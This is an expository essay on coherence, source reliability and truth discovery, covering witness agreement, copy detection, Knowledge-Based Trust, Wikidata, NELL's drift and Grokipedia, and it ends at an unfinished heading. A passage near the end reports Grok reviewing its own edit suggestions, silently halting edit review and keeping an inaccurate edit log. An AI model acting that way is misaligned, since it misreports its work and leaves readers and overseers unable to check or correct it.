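The other objection concerns what counts as holding other things equal. Huemer would also require each claim to have the same prior probability as its counterpart in the other set. The example above fails this test, since the claims have an average prior of 0.4 in the first set and 0.3 in the second. The extra requirement prevents reversals with three claims, but not with four. For example, suppose every claim in two sets of four has a prior of 0.37, and the probabilities that zero, one, two, three or four claims are false are (0.1, 0, 0.54, 0, 0.36) in the first set and (0.1, 0.09, 0, 0.81, 0) in the second. The first set is more probable at x = 0.1, by 0.95 to 0.91, but the second is more probable at x = 0.5, by 0.41 to 0.39.

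According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* defends BonJour by reading him as saying only that a single report leaves the claim no more likely than not, with a probability of 0.5. Two such independent reports can make a claim very probable. But if the claim started at 0.05, a report that raises it to 0.5 has a likelihood ratio of 19, which makes it stronger evidence than a report from the source that is right nine times in ten. On this reading, BonJour does not disagree with Lewis about the witnesses.

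Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, argues that the results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. For instance, two pages might both mention that the move followed the same power cut.

### Explanation instead of probability

Thagard's algorithm, which accepts and rejects claims according to what explains what, offers a way around the proof. In the earlier example, a single report from an unknown witness left "truthful" and "misleading" tied. With two reports, Poston adds two facts to the evidence: the witnesses describe the same event, and no contact between them has been observed. Truth-telling explains this agreement well, so the model then favours "truthful".

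Truth-telling is presumably the better explanation of agreement because misleading witnesses would have told different stories. If so, a single report is already evidence. Suppose a source is equally likely to be truthful or misleading, and a misleading source picks one of five wrong databases at random. The source names MongoDB 50% of the time when MongoDB is correct and 10% of the time when another database is correct, so its report is five times as likely if MongoDB is correct. Thagard's model does not count this support until there is a second report.

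Olsson doubts that explanatory coherence escapes the impossibility theorems either, because Thagard's framework can in principle be translated into probabilities. Thagard is unsure how to define a degree of coherence. His algorithm does not need one, since it only looks for the best way to divide the claims into accepted and rejected, but it also does not indicate how confident the assistant should be.

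In a second paper, *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021), Poston accepts the theorem but disputes what philosophers have concluded from it. He once noticed an odd shadow in a child's bedroom at night and dismissed it. A day later, his two-year-old came out of the room and said something like "snake", which he took for play. A few days after that, his six-year-old said, "Oh, it's a snake". He connected the three events only then, and a search of the room turned up a snake. Poston argues that learning that reports cohere can make each one relevant, even if none had changed one's mind before.

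This is a believable account of how people notice evidence. An ideal reasoner, who had considered from the start how often children mention snakes when there is one in the house, would have given each event a little weight. People and language models are not ideal reasoners, so the story is still useful in practice. An assistant that discards every report too weak to change its conclusions will never detect that several of them agree. Assistants should keep these reports without admitting what they claim.

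### Agreement as a fallible sign

More coherence might usually mean more truth, even if it does not always. In *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, Angere (2007) defends coherence as a fallible indication of probability. In computer simulations, Angere found that, for almost all the well-known measures of coherence, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases. That proportion depends on which cases the simulation generates, so designers should be careful about relying on it.

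Roche proved in later work that assuming that a set of claims is coherent raises the probability of each claim in it. The increase may be small, and according to both Roche and the Stanford Encyclopedia, coherentists should take little comfort from it.

Agreement may be more useful as evidence about sources than as evidence that their claims are true. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that, by some measures, more coherence makes it more probable that the sources are reliable, at least in a standard case. In Olsson's model of two sources, if each has an even chance of being reliable, agreement on a claim with a prior probability of 0.5 raises that chance to 0.60, while agreement on a claim with a prior probability of 0.05 raises it to 0.91. Shogenji's measure ranks the two cases correctly, with scores of 2 and 20, and in this model it would do so for any initial chance of reliability strictly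 between 0 and 1. But Schubert later proved that no coherence measure tracks reliability in every case. The inference also requires independent sources, since a page and its copy would agree on a surprising claim as readily as on any other.

### Clues and crossing entries

The proof about witnesses does not refute weak foundationalism. If each report raises the probability of a claim a little and the reports are conditionally independent, together they raise it more than any one does alone. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Against Coherence*, a review of Olsson's 2005 book, notes that the need for individual credibility is a problem for BonJour. Lewis's account is unaffected because he required individual credibility. Because of the impossibility theorems, weak foundationalists can't assume that the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more probable one. But incoherence is still a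 good reason to re-examine a set, since claims that contradict one another cannot all be true.

The philosopher Susan Haack developed an intermediate theory called foundherentism, which she explained by comparing beliefs to entries in a crossword. A solver has two reasons to accept an entry if it answers the clue and fits the entries that cross it. The clues correspond to experience and the crossing entries to a person's other beliefs. The entries can support one another without vicious circularity because each also has a clue. A solver who ignored the clues could fill the grid with words that fit together but were all wrong.

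For the assistant, the connection settings and the output of last night's backup job are like crossword clues, and its notes are like entries. A note based on the backup job's output is a useful check on the PostgreSQL note, but a backup procedure that the assistant inferred from the PostgreSQL note isn't, because it would fit even if that note were wrong.

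## Whether a source's track record can be measured without relying on agreement

Checking a source can be circular, just as checking a claim can. To score a setup guide's past claims, an assistant needs a list of facts to compare them with, and that list may have come from the guide.

The best-known example of this kind of bootstrapping is a case the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a driver called Roxanne trusts her petrol gauge without evidence that it works. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, without ever checking the tank. If the gauge works, every step in her reasoning is reliable, so her conclusion seems to be justified under reliabilism.

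Stewart Cohen made the same point about colour vision in 2002 and called the result easy knowledge. He argued that the problem affects any theory on which people can learn from a source before they know that it is reliable. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that requiring this knowledge first raises the threat of scepticism, because people would need another source to establish the reliability of the first one, and so on.

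Some philosophers say that Roxanne goes wrong by running a "no-lose investigation", one that could never have counted against the gauge. Software designers can easily apply this diagnosis by asking, before they trust a score, what result would have lowered it.

### A store that grades its own sources

Suppose an AI system's store records which database each of 200 projects uses, and every entry comes from one site that is right 70% of the time. If an engineer grades that site against the store, the site scores 200 out of 200. Another site works independently and is right 90% of the time. If each site's mistakes are spread evenly over five wrong databases, the better site agrees with the store on only about 64% of projects. A rule that requires 80% agreement with the store would keep admitting claims from the worse site and reject those from the better one.

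An engineer could remove a site's own claims before grading the site against the rest, but the remaining claims come from other sources, and nobody has established how reliable those are either.

### Estimating truth and accuracy together

Truth discovery algorithms start without knowing which claims are true or which sources are accurate, and use each to estimate the other. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, use a loop that, leaving copying aside for now, runs as follows:

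1. Give every source the same accuracy A, such as 0.8.
2. Convert each accuracy into a voting weight, w = nA / (1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong values.
3. For each value, multiply the weights of the sources that give it. A value that no source gives has a weight of 1. Divide by the total for all possible values to get the probability that the value is true.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gives.
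5. Repeat from step 2 until the accuracies settle.

The weight is the likelihood ratio from the earlier examples, such as 45 for a source that is right nine times in ten when there are five possible wrong databases.

*Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) describes a case in which two people label an image differently, and their answers about another image break the tie. The table below adapts this case to databases, using invented data.

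| Project | Guide's site | MongoDB page's site | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's project | PostgreSQL | MongoDB | No claim |
| Second project | MySQL | SQLite | SQLite |
| Third project | Redis | Redis | Redis |

In the first round, every source has a weight of 5 × 0.8/0.2 = 20. PostgreSQL and MongoDB each get 20, and the four databases that nobody names get 1 each, so PostgreSQL and MongoDB each have a probability of 20/44, or 0.45. For the second project, two sources name SQLite, so its probability is 400/424, or 0.94. The guide's site then has an accuracy of (0.45 + 0.05 + 1.00)/3 = 0.50, which reduces its weight to 5.

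| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of PostgreSQL | – | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Probability of MongoDB | – | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy of guide's site | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy of page's site | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of wiki | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

This method favors the page's site in the dispute about the assistant's project because the wiki agrees with the site about a different project. It is better than Roxanne's method because a source can fail the test. But a source can fail only by disagreeing with other sources, so its track record still measures agreement.

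The loop's estimates are also much too confident for so little data. By the sixth round the probability of MongoDB is 0.99, although no new report has arrived. Adding ten imaginary claims to each source's record, eight of them true, keeps that probability at 0.56. The loop also starts by treating all databases as equally likely, so it does not account for how rarely projects change databases.

### When copies outvote the truth

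False reports can spread widely. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs. Dong and colleagues use an example to show how copying affects a vote among sources. Five sources list where five computer scientists work, and only source 1 is right about all five scientists. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added an error of its own.

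| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
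| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote is wrong about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Weighting the votes by accuracy makes matters worse, because sources 3 and 4 agree with the majority every time and so appear to be the most accurate.

Shared mistakes can reveal copying. Two good sources often give the same true value but, like Lewis's false witnesses, rarely make the same mistake independently. Suppose sources err 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its values. Each item the two sources have in common then changes the odds that one copied from the other.

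| The two sources give | Odds of copying multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The same true value | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 400 |
| Different values | 0.2 |

If the initial probability of copying is 0.2, three shared truths raise it only to 0.30, but one shared mistake raises it to 0.99.

Detecting copying from shared mistakes requires knowing which shared values are mistakes, so the algorithm has to re-estimate copying each time it updates its estimate of the truth. At first it gives a probability of 0.87 that sources 1 and 2 are linked, because they agree on three researchers. It also discounts the votes of likely copiers, which puts Google ahead of Washington as Halevy's affiliation by 1.30 votes to 1.24. Once Google is counted as true, the values that sources 1 and 2 share all appear to be true, and the probability of a link between them falls to 0.18. For sources 3, 4 and 5 it stays at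 0.97 or more. Google's lead then grows to 1.85 votes against 1.25.

This gets every researcher right except Carey. When the algorithm also estimates accuracy, it corrects Carey's entry in the fourth round. By the eleventh, it estimates the five sources' accuracies as 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, compared with true values of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Dong and colleagues also tested the method on author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores. They compared the results with the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

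| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Accuracy weights, ignoring copying | 79% |
| Copy detection, with equal accuracies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with credit for similar author lists | 89% |

Accuracy weights helped here even without copy detection. In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, they did worse than a simple vote.

The covers were also used to check the estimated accuracies. For the 46 stores that listed more than ten of the 100 books, the actual average accuracy was 0.54. The best version of the method estimated it at 0.61, and its estimates for individual stores were off by 0.08 on average. TruthFinder, an earlier algorithm by Yin, Han and Yu, estimated the average at 0.91 when run without credit for similar values. It calculates the chance that at least one of the sources that give a value is right, and ignores the sources that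 disagree. A value given by two sources, each with an accuracy of 0.8, therefore scores 0.96 before any correction, even if ten other sources contradict it.

Copy detection can also fail. In one simulation, independent sources were wrong 90% of the time and agreed so seldom that the copied values still won. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that inferring copying requires many sources and can confuse copying with correlated truth.

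The database case is also difficult because the right answer may have changed. If the project has moved off PostgreSQL, any page that hasn't been updated still names it. These pages share a mistake, so the basic method may treat them as copies even if they were written independently. Dong and colleagues recognise that outdated values are common errors and offer an extension for cases where some errors are more likely than others, but their model covers only one snapshot of the data.

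The project might also use both databases. Most truth discovery methods assume one true value per question, according to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015). When a question has several true values, a single accuracy score cannot distinguish a source that leaves out true values from one that adds false ones.

### Scoring web pages by their facts

Search engines have long rated pages by their links. PageRank, Google's original method, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it, which mostly measures popularity. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, instead scored pages by the share of their factual claims that were correct.

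Sixteen extraction programs collected 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages. They made far more mistakes than the pages did, so a simple truth discovery loop would rate good pages as unreliable because of extraction errors. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. But the extractors produce twelve reports of each nationality, so counting reports gives a tie.

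The model first estimates whether a page contains the extracted claim. Each extractor has a rate R at which it finds claims that are present and a rate Q at which it reports claims that are absent. If an extractor reports the claim, the odds that the claim is on the page are multiplied by R/Q. If it doesn't report the claim, they are multiplied by (1 − R)/(1 − Q). The best extractor in the example has an R of 0.99 and a Q of 0.01, so its report multiplies the odds by 99. A report from the worst one multiplies them by about 1, so it barely changes them. After this step, four pages support "American" and two support "Kenyan". If each page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong answers, the probability of "American" is 0.995.

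The model then sets a page's accuracy to the average probability of its facts, giving less weight to facts that may not be on the page. If a page yields too few facts, the model can pool it with other pages on the same site, which is one practical answer to the generality problem.

The scores had little relation to PageRank. Dong and colleagues checked 100 random sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, while all 15 were in the bottom half by factual accuracy.

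When the model began with outside information, using source accuracies based on the public knowledge graph Freebase instead of 0.8 for every source, its average squared error on whether facts were true fell from 0.105 to 0.054. This probably overstates the benefit, since the test labels also relied on Freebase and the paper describes no held-out set. Freebase is also itself a store of claims, so the labels partly measured agreement with it. They counted a fact as false if Freebase had only a different value for the same property. If Freebase listed one of a person's two children, a page that named the other would be marked wrong. The model also did not detect copying between sources, which Dong and colleagues considered an unsolved problem for billions of sources.

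### Judging algorithms without the answers

Researchers comparing algorithms also have few verified truths to test them against. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) reports that no method was consistently better than the others, and that the verified samples used for testing generally cover less than 10% of a dataset. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), which compares twelve methods, reports that such sparse samples bias the comparison.

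Singleton and Booth instead state principles that any reasonable algorithm should satisfy and test algorithms against them. They prove that some of these principles cannot all hold at once, and that Sums, a well-known algorithm, violates several of the more basic ones.

Sums sets a source's score to the total belief in its claims, whereas the method above uses the average. In Singleton and Booth's image example, one person agrees with two others about one image and also labels a disputed image. Sums gives that person a score of 1 and the other two 0.71. The other two score lower only because they made fewer claims. A store that used such scores would favour prolific sources. The scores are also not probabilities, so a designer cannot use them in Bayes' rule. Singleton and Booth's framework assumes that sources do not copy one another or collude.

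### Source scores in recent retrieval systems

Several recent systems for retrieval-augmented generation weight documents by source, but often not by the source's record of accuracy. *W-RAG* (2026), for example, weights each document collection mainly by how well its topics match the request, and also gives more weight to collections with more documents, up to 200.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its source type. The weight is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.95 therefore ties with a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.50. These weights are assumptions about health sources, not estimates from data, and they give a careful blogger the same weight as a careless one.

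The system in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) scores the documents it used after each query and updates the reliability of their sources. If the scores reward documents for supporting the answer the model gave, this is bootstrapping, because the model's own answer is treated as the truth. The system also chooses sources in proportion to their past usefulness, so a source that does badly at first will have few chances to recover.

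Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, asked five language models to rate the authority of websites. The best result, from a model that saw only the sites' domain names, was a rank correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 would be perfect agreement. PageRank is a doubtful standard for reliability, however, because gossip sites can score highly on it. The paper also tested the ratings on 120 yes/no questions with known answers, on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, which is more relevant here. Selecting documents by the models' authority ratings made the final answers more accurate. This is evidence that authority helps, though 120 questions cannot show how much to trust any one site.

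### Checking against something outside

To measure a source's accuracy without relying on agreement, a designer has to check some claims against evidence that the sources did not supply. Book covers provided that evidence for the bookstores, and the project's new connection settings may later provide it for the MongoDB page. A designer can also keep some verified facts out of the truth discovery loop and use them to test the accuracy estimates it produces.

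These checks don't answer Cohen, because someone who reads a book cover relies on eyesight they may never have verified. A designer only needs the source to be able to fail the check, and the two to be unlikely to go wrong in the same way. A book cover and a bookstore's listing meet this condition fairly well, but a wiki and a knowledge graph built from it do not.

A short audit leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a source is right about 18 of 20 randomly chosen claims, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%. Suppose, as before, that the prior probability that a project has moved is 0.05, and that the source is equally accurate whether or not it has moved. The source's report of a move would then raise the probability to 0.11 if its accuracy is 70%, or to 0.63 if its accuracy is 97%. Checking 200 claims and finding 180 correct narrows the interval to between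 85% and 93%.

The claims that someone can check may also be unrepresentative. The assistant can check claims about a project's settings when its code is public, but authors can read that code too, so they probably make fewer mistakes about it. If so, a track record built from these claims will overstate the source's reliability on private systems.

New sources have no track record. The 2009 method and Knowledge-Based Trust both start them at 0.8, while the reranking system starts them at 0.35. This default matters for much of the web, since fewer than 6% of pages and about a fifth of sites yielded the five facts Knowledge-Based Trust needed to score them. A designer can instead estimate a new source's reliability from similar sources, but then a new author on a good site gets credit for other people's accuracy. It seems safer to defer admitting a new source's claims while checking a random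 sample of them.

Sources that change are harder to handle, because an old record can hide recent errors. Suppose a site is right about 190 of its first 200 claims, then changes owners and is right about only 10 of the next 20. Its lifetime record is still 91%. A record of the last 20 claims would show the drop to 50%, but a record that short is noisy. A source with a constant accuracy of 90% would fall below an 80% threshold in about 4% of samples of 20 claims.

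## How knowledge graphs combine consistency checks and sources

Few large knowledge bases calculate how reliable each source has been. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph edited by volunteers, asks editors to cite a source for every claim and uses automatic checks to find claims that fit badly with the rest. These checks mostly produce warnings, so a claim can be admitted because it has a cited source and remain even though it conflicts with other claims.

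### Triples, types and constraints

In a knowledge graph, a fact such as (project, uses database, PostgreSQL) is a triple of subject, relation and object. Other triples assign types to things and arrange the types in a hierarchy. For example, PostgreSQL is a relational database system, and every relational database system is software. A constraint specifies what types of things a relation should connect. "Uses database" might require its subject to be software and its object to be a database system, so (project, uses database, Tuesday) would violate it.

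Type constraints detect nonsensical claims and some confusions between things with the same name. They cannot determine whether a project uses PostgreSQL or MongoDB, because both are database systems. A rule allowing only one database per project would detect the conflict but would not show which claim is wrong.

### How Wikidata stores conflicting claims

*Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) explains that, besides its triple, every Wikidata statement should have at least one reference giving its source and can have qualifiers that add details. For example, a figure for income per person in Albany, New Zealand, has qualifiers for the year (2018) and the census that produced it.

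Each statement also has a rank: preferred, normal or deprecated. Editors use the deprecated rank mainly for errors. If a value used to be true, they usually keep it at normal rank and add an end date. If the project has moved to MongoDB, an editor can keep "PostgreSQL, until November 2026" at normal rank and make MongoDB preferred. Many programs read a simplified version of Wikidata that contains only the highest-ranked statements for each relation, so they would find only MongoDB. If the editors can't tell which claim is right, they can leave both at normal rank, and those programs will find both.

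*Wikidata on MARS* (2020) expresses Wikidata's contents in formal logic. It treats constraints as signals that something is questionable, not as part of what the data mean. When a constraint produces a warning, an editor can change the statement, the type hierarchy or the constraint itself.

### How well the references and constraints work

Under Wikidata's guidelines, references should be relevant, authoritative and easy to access. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) treats a reference as relevant if it supports the claim, and as authoritative if its source meets Wikipedia's definition of a reliable source. Amaral and colleagues found that most references do well on all three criteria, according to *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025).

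Reference counts can be misleading, because some references record only that a claim came from Wikipedia or a sister site, which Wikidata's policy does not accept as sources. *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for measuring how richly Wikidata describes something, excludes these references. It then gives equal weight to the total number of remaining references per statement and the number of distinct ones per statement. Ten statements that all cite one page would score 0.55, while ten statements with ten different references would score 1. The higher score doesn't show that the ten references are independent.

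Constraint violations affect a small share of Wikidata's statements, but the graph is very large. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) found that fewer than 1% of statements violated the type constraints that Wikidata classes as normal. Fixing the violations of mandatory type constraints would have taken about 44,000 edits, and fixing the rest would have taken 4.7 million.

Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026) report in *WiCleanData* that Wikidata currently has about six million type violations and that many of the flagged facts are valid. For example, Wikidata lists the film *The Mask* as a notable work of Max, whom it classes as an individual animal. It flags this fact because the constraint on "notable work" does not include that type.

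The type hierarchy can be wrong too. Peng and colleagues found a chain of links that made "film" a kind of "condition". In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) look for items in two classes that should share no members, then trace each violation to the statement that caused it. One wrong link near the top of the hierarchy can put thousands of items in contradictory classes, so correcting it can remove thousands of violations.

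Peng and colleagues also built a strict version of the graph. They used three language models to repair the hierarchy, simplified the constraints, and kept only facts that satisfied them. This removed about 30 million of 450 million facts, or 7%, because of missing or incorrect types. The smaller graph performed about as well as the original, or better, on most of the tasks they tried, but worse on some measures of clustering. Like the strict consistency gates for agent memory, this version excludes some true claims because of gaps in the existing data, but they did not report how many of the removed facts were true.

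### Wikipedia's ratings of sources

Wikipedia's rules put more weight on the source. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, describe two policies and a guideline. One policy requires that editors be able to attribute information to reliable, published sources, the other bars them from adding their own original analysis, and the guideline explains how to judge which sources are reliable. An editor who has seen the project's MongoDB server therefore can't cite that observation until a reliable source publishes it.

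English Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of sources that come up often, with ratings that include "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "blacklisted". The list discourages the use of poor sources but does not strictly prevent it. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, count 880 web domains on the list. In the articles they studied, 2.9% of citations were to "generally unreliable" sources, and 21.8% of articles had at least one such citation. Most citations were to sources the list does not rate.

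Editors decide the ratings through discussion. They may consider a source's past mistakes but don't calculate its accuracy on a random sample of claims. In Goldman's terms, the community's approval gives a claim weak justification, and the claim has strong justification only if the ratings are right.

### NELL's constraints and its drift

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) in January 2010. It read the web 24 hours a day, with no editors choosing its sources and no ratings of web pages. Mitchell and Gupta (2018) report in *Never-Ending Learning* that it acquired 120 million beliefs, each with a confidence score.

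NELL learned from a few examples, a method that easily goes wrong. Given Paris, Pittsburgh and Seattle as cities, a program can find phrases that occur with them, such as "mayor of" and "live in", and then look for other words that follow those phrases. It finds San Francisco and Berlin, but also "denial", because people write about living in denial. The program then finds the phrase "traits such as" before "denial" and uses it to add "anxiety" and "selfishness" to its list of cities.

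To prevent this, the researchers had NELL learn many categories and relations at once and required them to be consistent with one another, an approach they called coupling. If NELL recorded that X played Y, X had to be an athlete and Y a sport. NELL also could not put a phrase in two mutually exclusive categories, so "denial" could not be a city if NELL had already classified it as an emotion.

NELL used several components to extract claims from the web. One used the surrounding phrases, another used lists and tables, and a third used the form of the words themselves. The 2010 version admitted a candidate claim if it passed the coupling checks and either one component assigned it high confidence or several proposed it with lower confidence. Agreement among the components was evidence that NELL had interpreted the pages correctly, but much weaker evidence that the pages were right.

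The constraints did not stop errors from accumulating. In one run of 67 days, NELL acquired about 242,000 beliefs, and the researchers estimated that 74% of them were correct. The estimate was 90% for beliefs from the first third of the run, 71% for the second and 57% for the last. NELL probably learned the easiest facts first, which would explain part of the decline, but early errors also produced later ones. For example, after NELL classed "internet cookies" as a baked good, it used the sentences "I deleted my internet cookies" and "I deleted my files" to class files as baked goods too. The 2010 version never withdrew a belief it had admitted.

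For its first six months NELL ran without help, and its accuracy lagged on about a quarter of its categories and relations. The researchers then began to spend about five minutes on each one every two weeks, correcting obvious mistakes. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, corrected the cookies error and restarted NELL's learning about baked goods. In later years people gave an average of 2.4 pieces of feedback a month for each category or relation. NELL's measured accuracy rose between 2010 and 2014, but the researchers also improved the software then, so the corrections may explain only part of the gain.

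### Both criteria in one probability

Google's Knowledge Vault combined evidence from web pages with a check of how well each claim fit an existing graph. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, who later wrote *Knowledge-Based Trust*, described it in 2014. Extraction programs collected candidate triples from text, tables and the structure of web pages. For each triple, a classifier combined the extractors' confidence with the number of sites where they found it. Counting each site once gave some protection against copying.

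A second part of the system used only Freebase, and no web pages, to estimate how likely each triple was to be true. One method followed paths through the graph. For example, a person whose brother attended a certain college is more likely than most people to have gone there too. Another method used a neural network that learned which things tend to be related.

In the final step, the researchers trained a classifier on both estimates to learn how much weight to give each. They did this instead of applying Bayes' rule with the graph as the source of the prior odds and the extractions as the source of the likelihood ratio.

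In one example, the extractors found two weak pieces of evidence that the ice hockey player Barry Richter had studied at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which gave the claim a probability of only 0.14. Freebase recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison. Because the claim fitted the graph, including the prior raised its probability to 0.61, a nearly tenfold increase in the odds.

The researchers also calibrated the scores, so that about 90% of the triples with a score of 0.9 should be true.

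| Triples in Knowledge Vault | Number |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 1.6 billion |
| Probability of at least 0.7 | 324 million |
| Probability of at least 0.9 | 271 million |
| Probability of at least 0.9, using extractors alone | About 100 million |

There are 271 million triples with a score of at least 0.9, about a third of which were new to Freebase. If the calibration is accurate, a designer who admits all 271 million should expect no more than about 27 million to be false.

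The researchers trained and calibrated the system on labels from Freebase, however, so Freebase's gaps and mistakes affect its scores. The system also had no measure of whether a page is usually right, which Knowledge-Based Trust later tried to add. A prior based on the existing graph also lowers the scores of true reports of change, such as a project's move to MongoDB.

### An encyclopedia written by a model

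A language model makes most of the decisions for Grokipedia that Wikipedia leaves to editors. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the site on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles by its model Grok, and the site now has more than six million. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 56% of the original articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. The two encyclopedias still cite different kinds of sources.

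| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources, 2025 | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources, 2025 | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite a "blacklisted" source, 2025 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations per 1,000 words, 2026 | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| Citations to news reporting, 2026 | 43.5% | 30.9% |

The 2025 figures, from Triedman and Mantzarlis, use ratings by Wikipedia's editors, so they partly measure agreement with Wikipedia's standards. But ratings based on outside experts gave a similar result, and the lowest-quality sites' share of citations was three times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Grokipedia also cited 1,050 shared conversations with Grok, a form of circular citation.

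The 2026 figures come from Mehdizadeh and colleagues, who compared 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. User-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs, made up 4.9 times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, while academic work made up 2.7 times as large a share on Wikipedia as on Grokipedia. When Grokipedia launched, Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic sites among its 100 most-cited domains than among Wikipedia's. The results are compatible because Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work instead of its website, so a scholarly book on Google Books counted as academic. Their categories describe the type of source, not its accuracy.

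Few of Grokipedia's claims seem to be outright false. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports a true rate of 79.1% and a false rate of 1.8% for Grokipedia, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for the paper's own encyclopedia, which a language model generated. The paper also describes Grokipedia articles that merge several people into one.

In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) describes a Grokipedia article that confused him with another man of the same name. It gave Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the minor league baseball career of a Bill Adair who died in 2002. A separate article about the journalist alone had 32 errors, only seven of which Adair classed as hallucinations, while Wikipedia's much shorter article had none. A knowledge graph gives each person a separate identifier, and a simple constraint on dates could flag a record that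 shows someone teaching journalism more than twenty years after his death.

In an early review, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger traced several inaccuracies to bad sources. He argues in *Grokipedia* that the system lacks the judgment to question a source, especially one that conflicts with others.

Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them. By February 2026, Grok was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. Grok therefore screens its own suggestions to some extent, but it is likely to miss the same mistakes when reviewing edits as when suggesting them.

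This process then stopped for months. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no decisions on suggestions after late April and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text. The edit log was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, it listed some suggestions as rejected that Grok had accepted and that appeared to be in the articles.

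Grok began rechecking some articles and processing suggestions again in late September, as CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported. In November, Adair still found the articles full of mistakes and often out of date.

### Who decides when fit and source disagree

| System | What admits a claim | What flags a problem | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | An editor, who should cite a reference | Constraint checks | Editors |
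| Wikipedia | An editor, who should cite a reliable source | Other editors, helped by source ratings | Editors, through discussion |
| NELL in 2010 | Confident reading that passes the coupling checks | Researchers' reviews | The program, unless a researcher corrects it |
| Knowledge Vault | A probability based on extractions and the graph | A low probability | Whoever sets the threshold |
| Grokipedia | Grok's choice of text and sources | Suggestions from readers and Grok | Grok |

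Each system would treat the MongoDB page differently. A Wikidata editor could add MongoDB next to PostgreSQL, cite the page, and leave the ranks to other editors. A Wikipedia editor would probably remove the claim if its only source was an unknown website, even if it was true. The 2010 version of NELL could have admitted both databases, since both pass a type check, and it would have withdrawn neither. Knowledge Vault would have given each database a probability, and both might have fallen below the threshold.

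The Wikidata method needs people to resolve conflicts, and six million open violations suggest that even a large community can't keep up. A coding assistant has no such community, but it has far fewer claims to manage. It could record both database claims with their sources and dates, and give neither the preferred rank until it can read the project's connection settings.

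## False beliefs that support one another

NELL's consistency checks did not stop its mistake about internet cookies from leading to another about computer files, because the two errors were consistent with each other. Isolated errors should be easier to catch because they usually conflict with something and rarely agree with one another. If errors that agree are much more likely to survive than isolated ones, a rule based on coherence will keep some of the falsehoods it should remove.

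### How a medical claim gained authority

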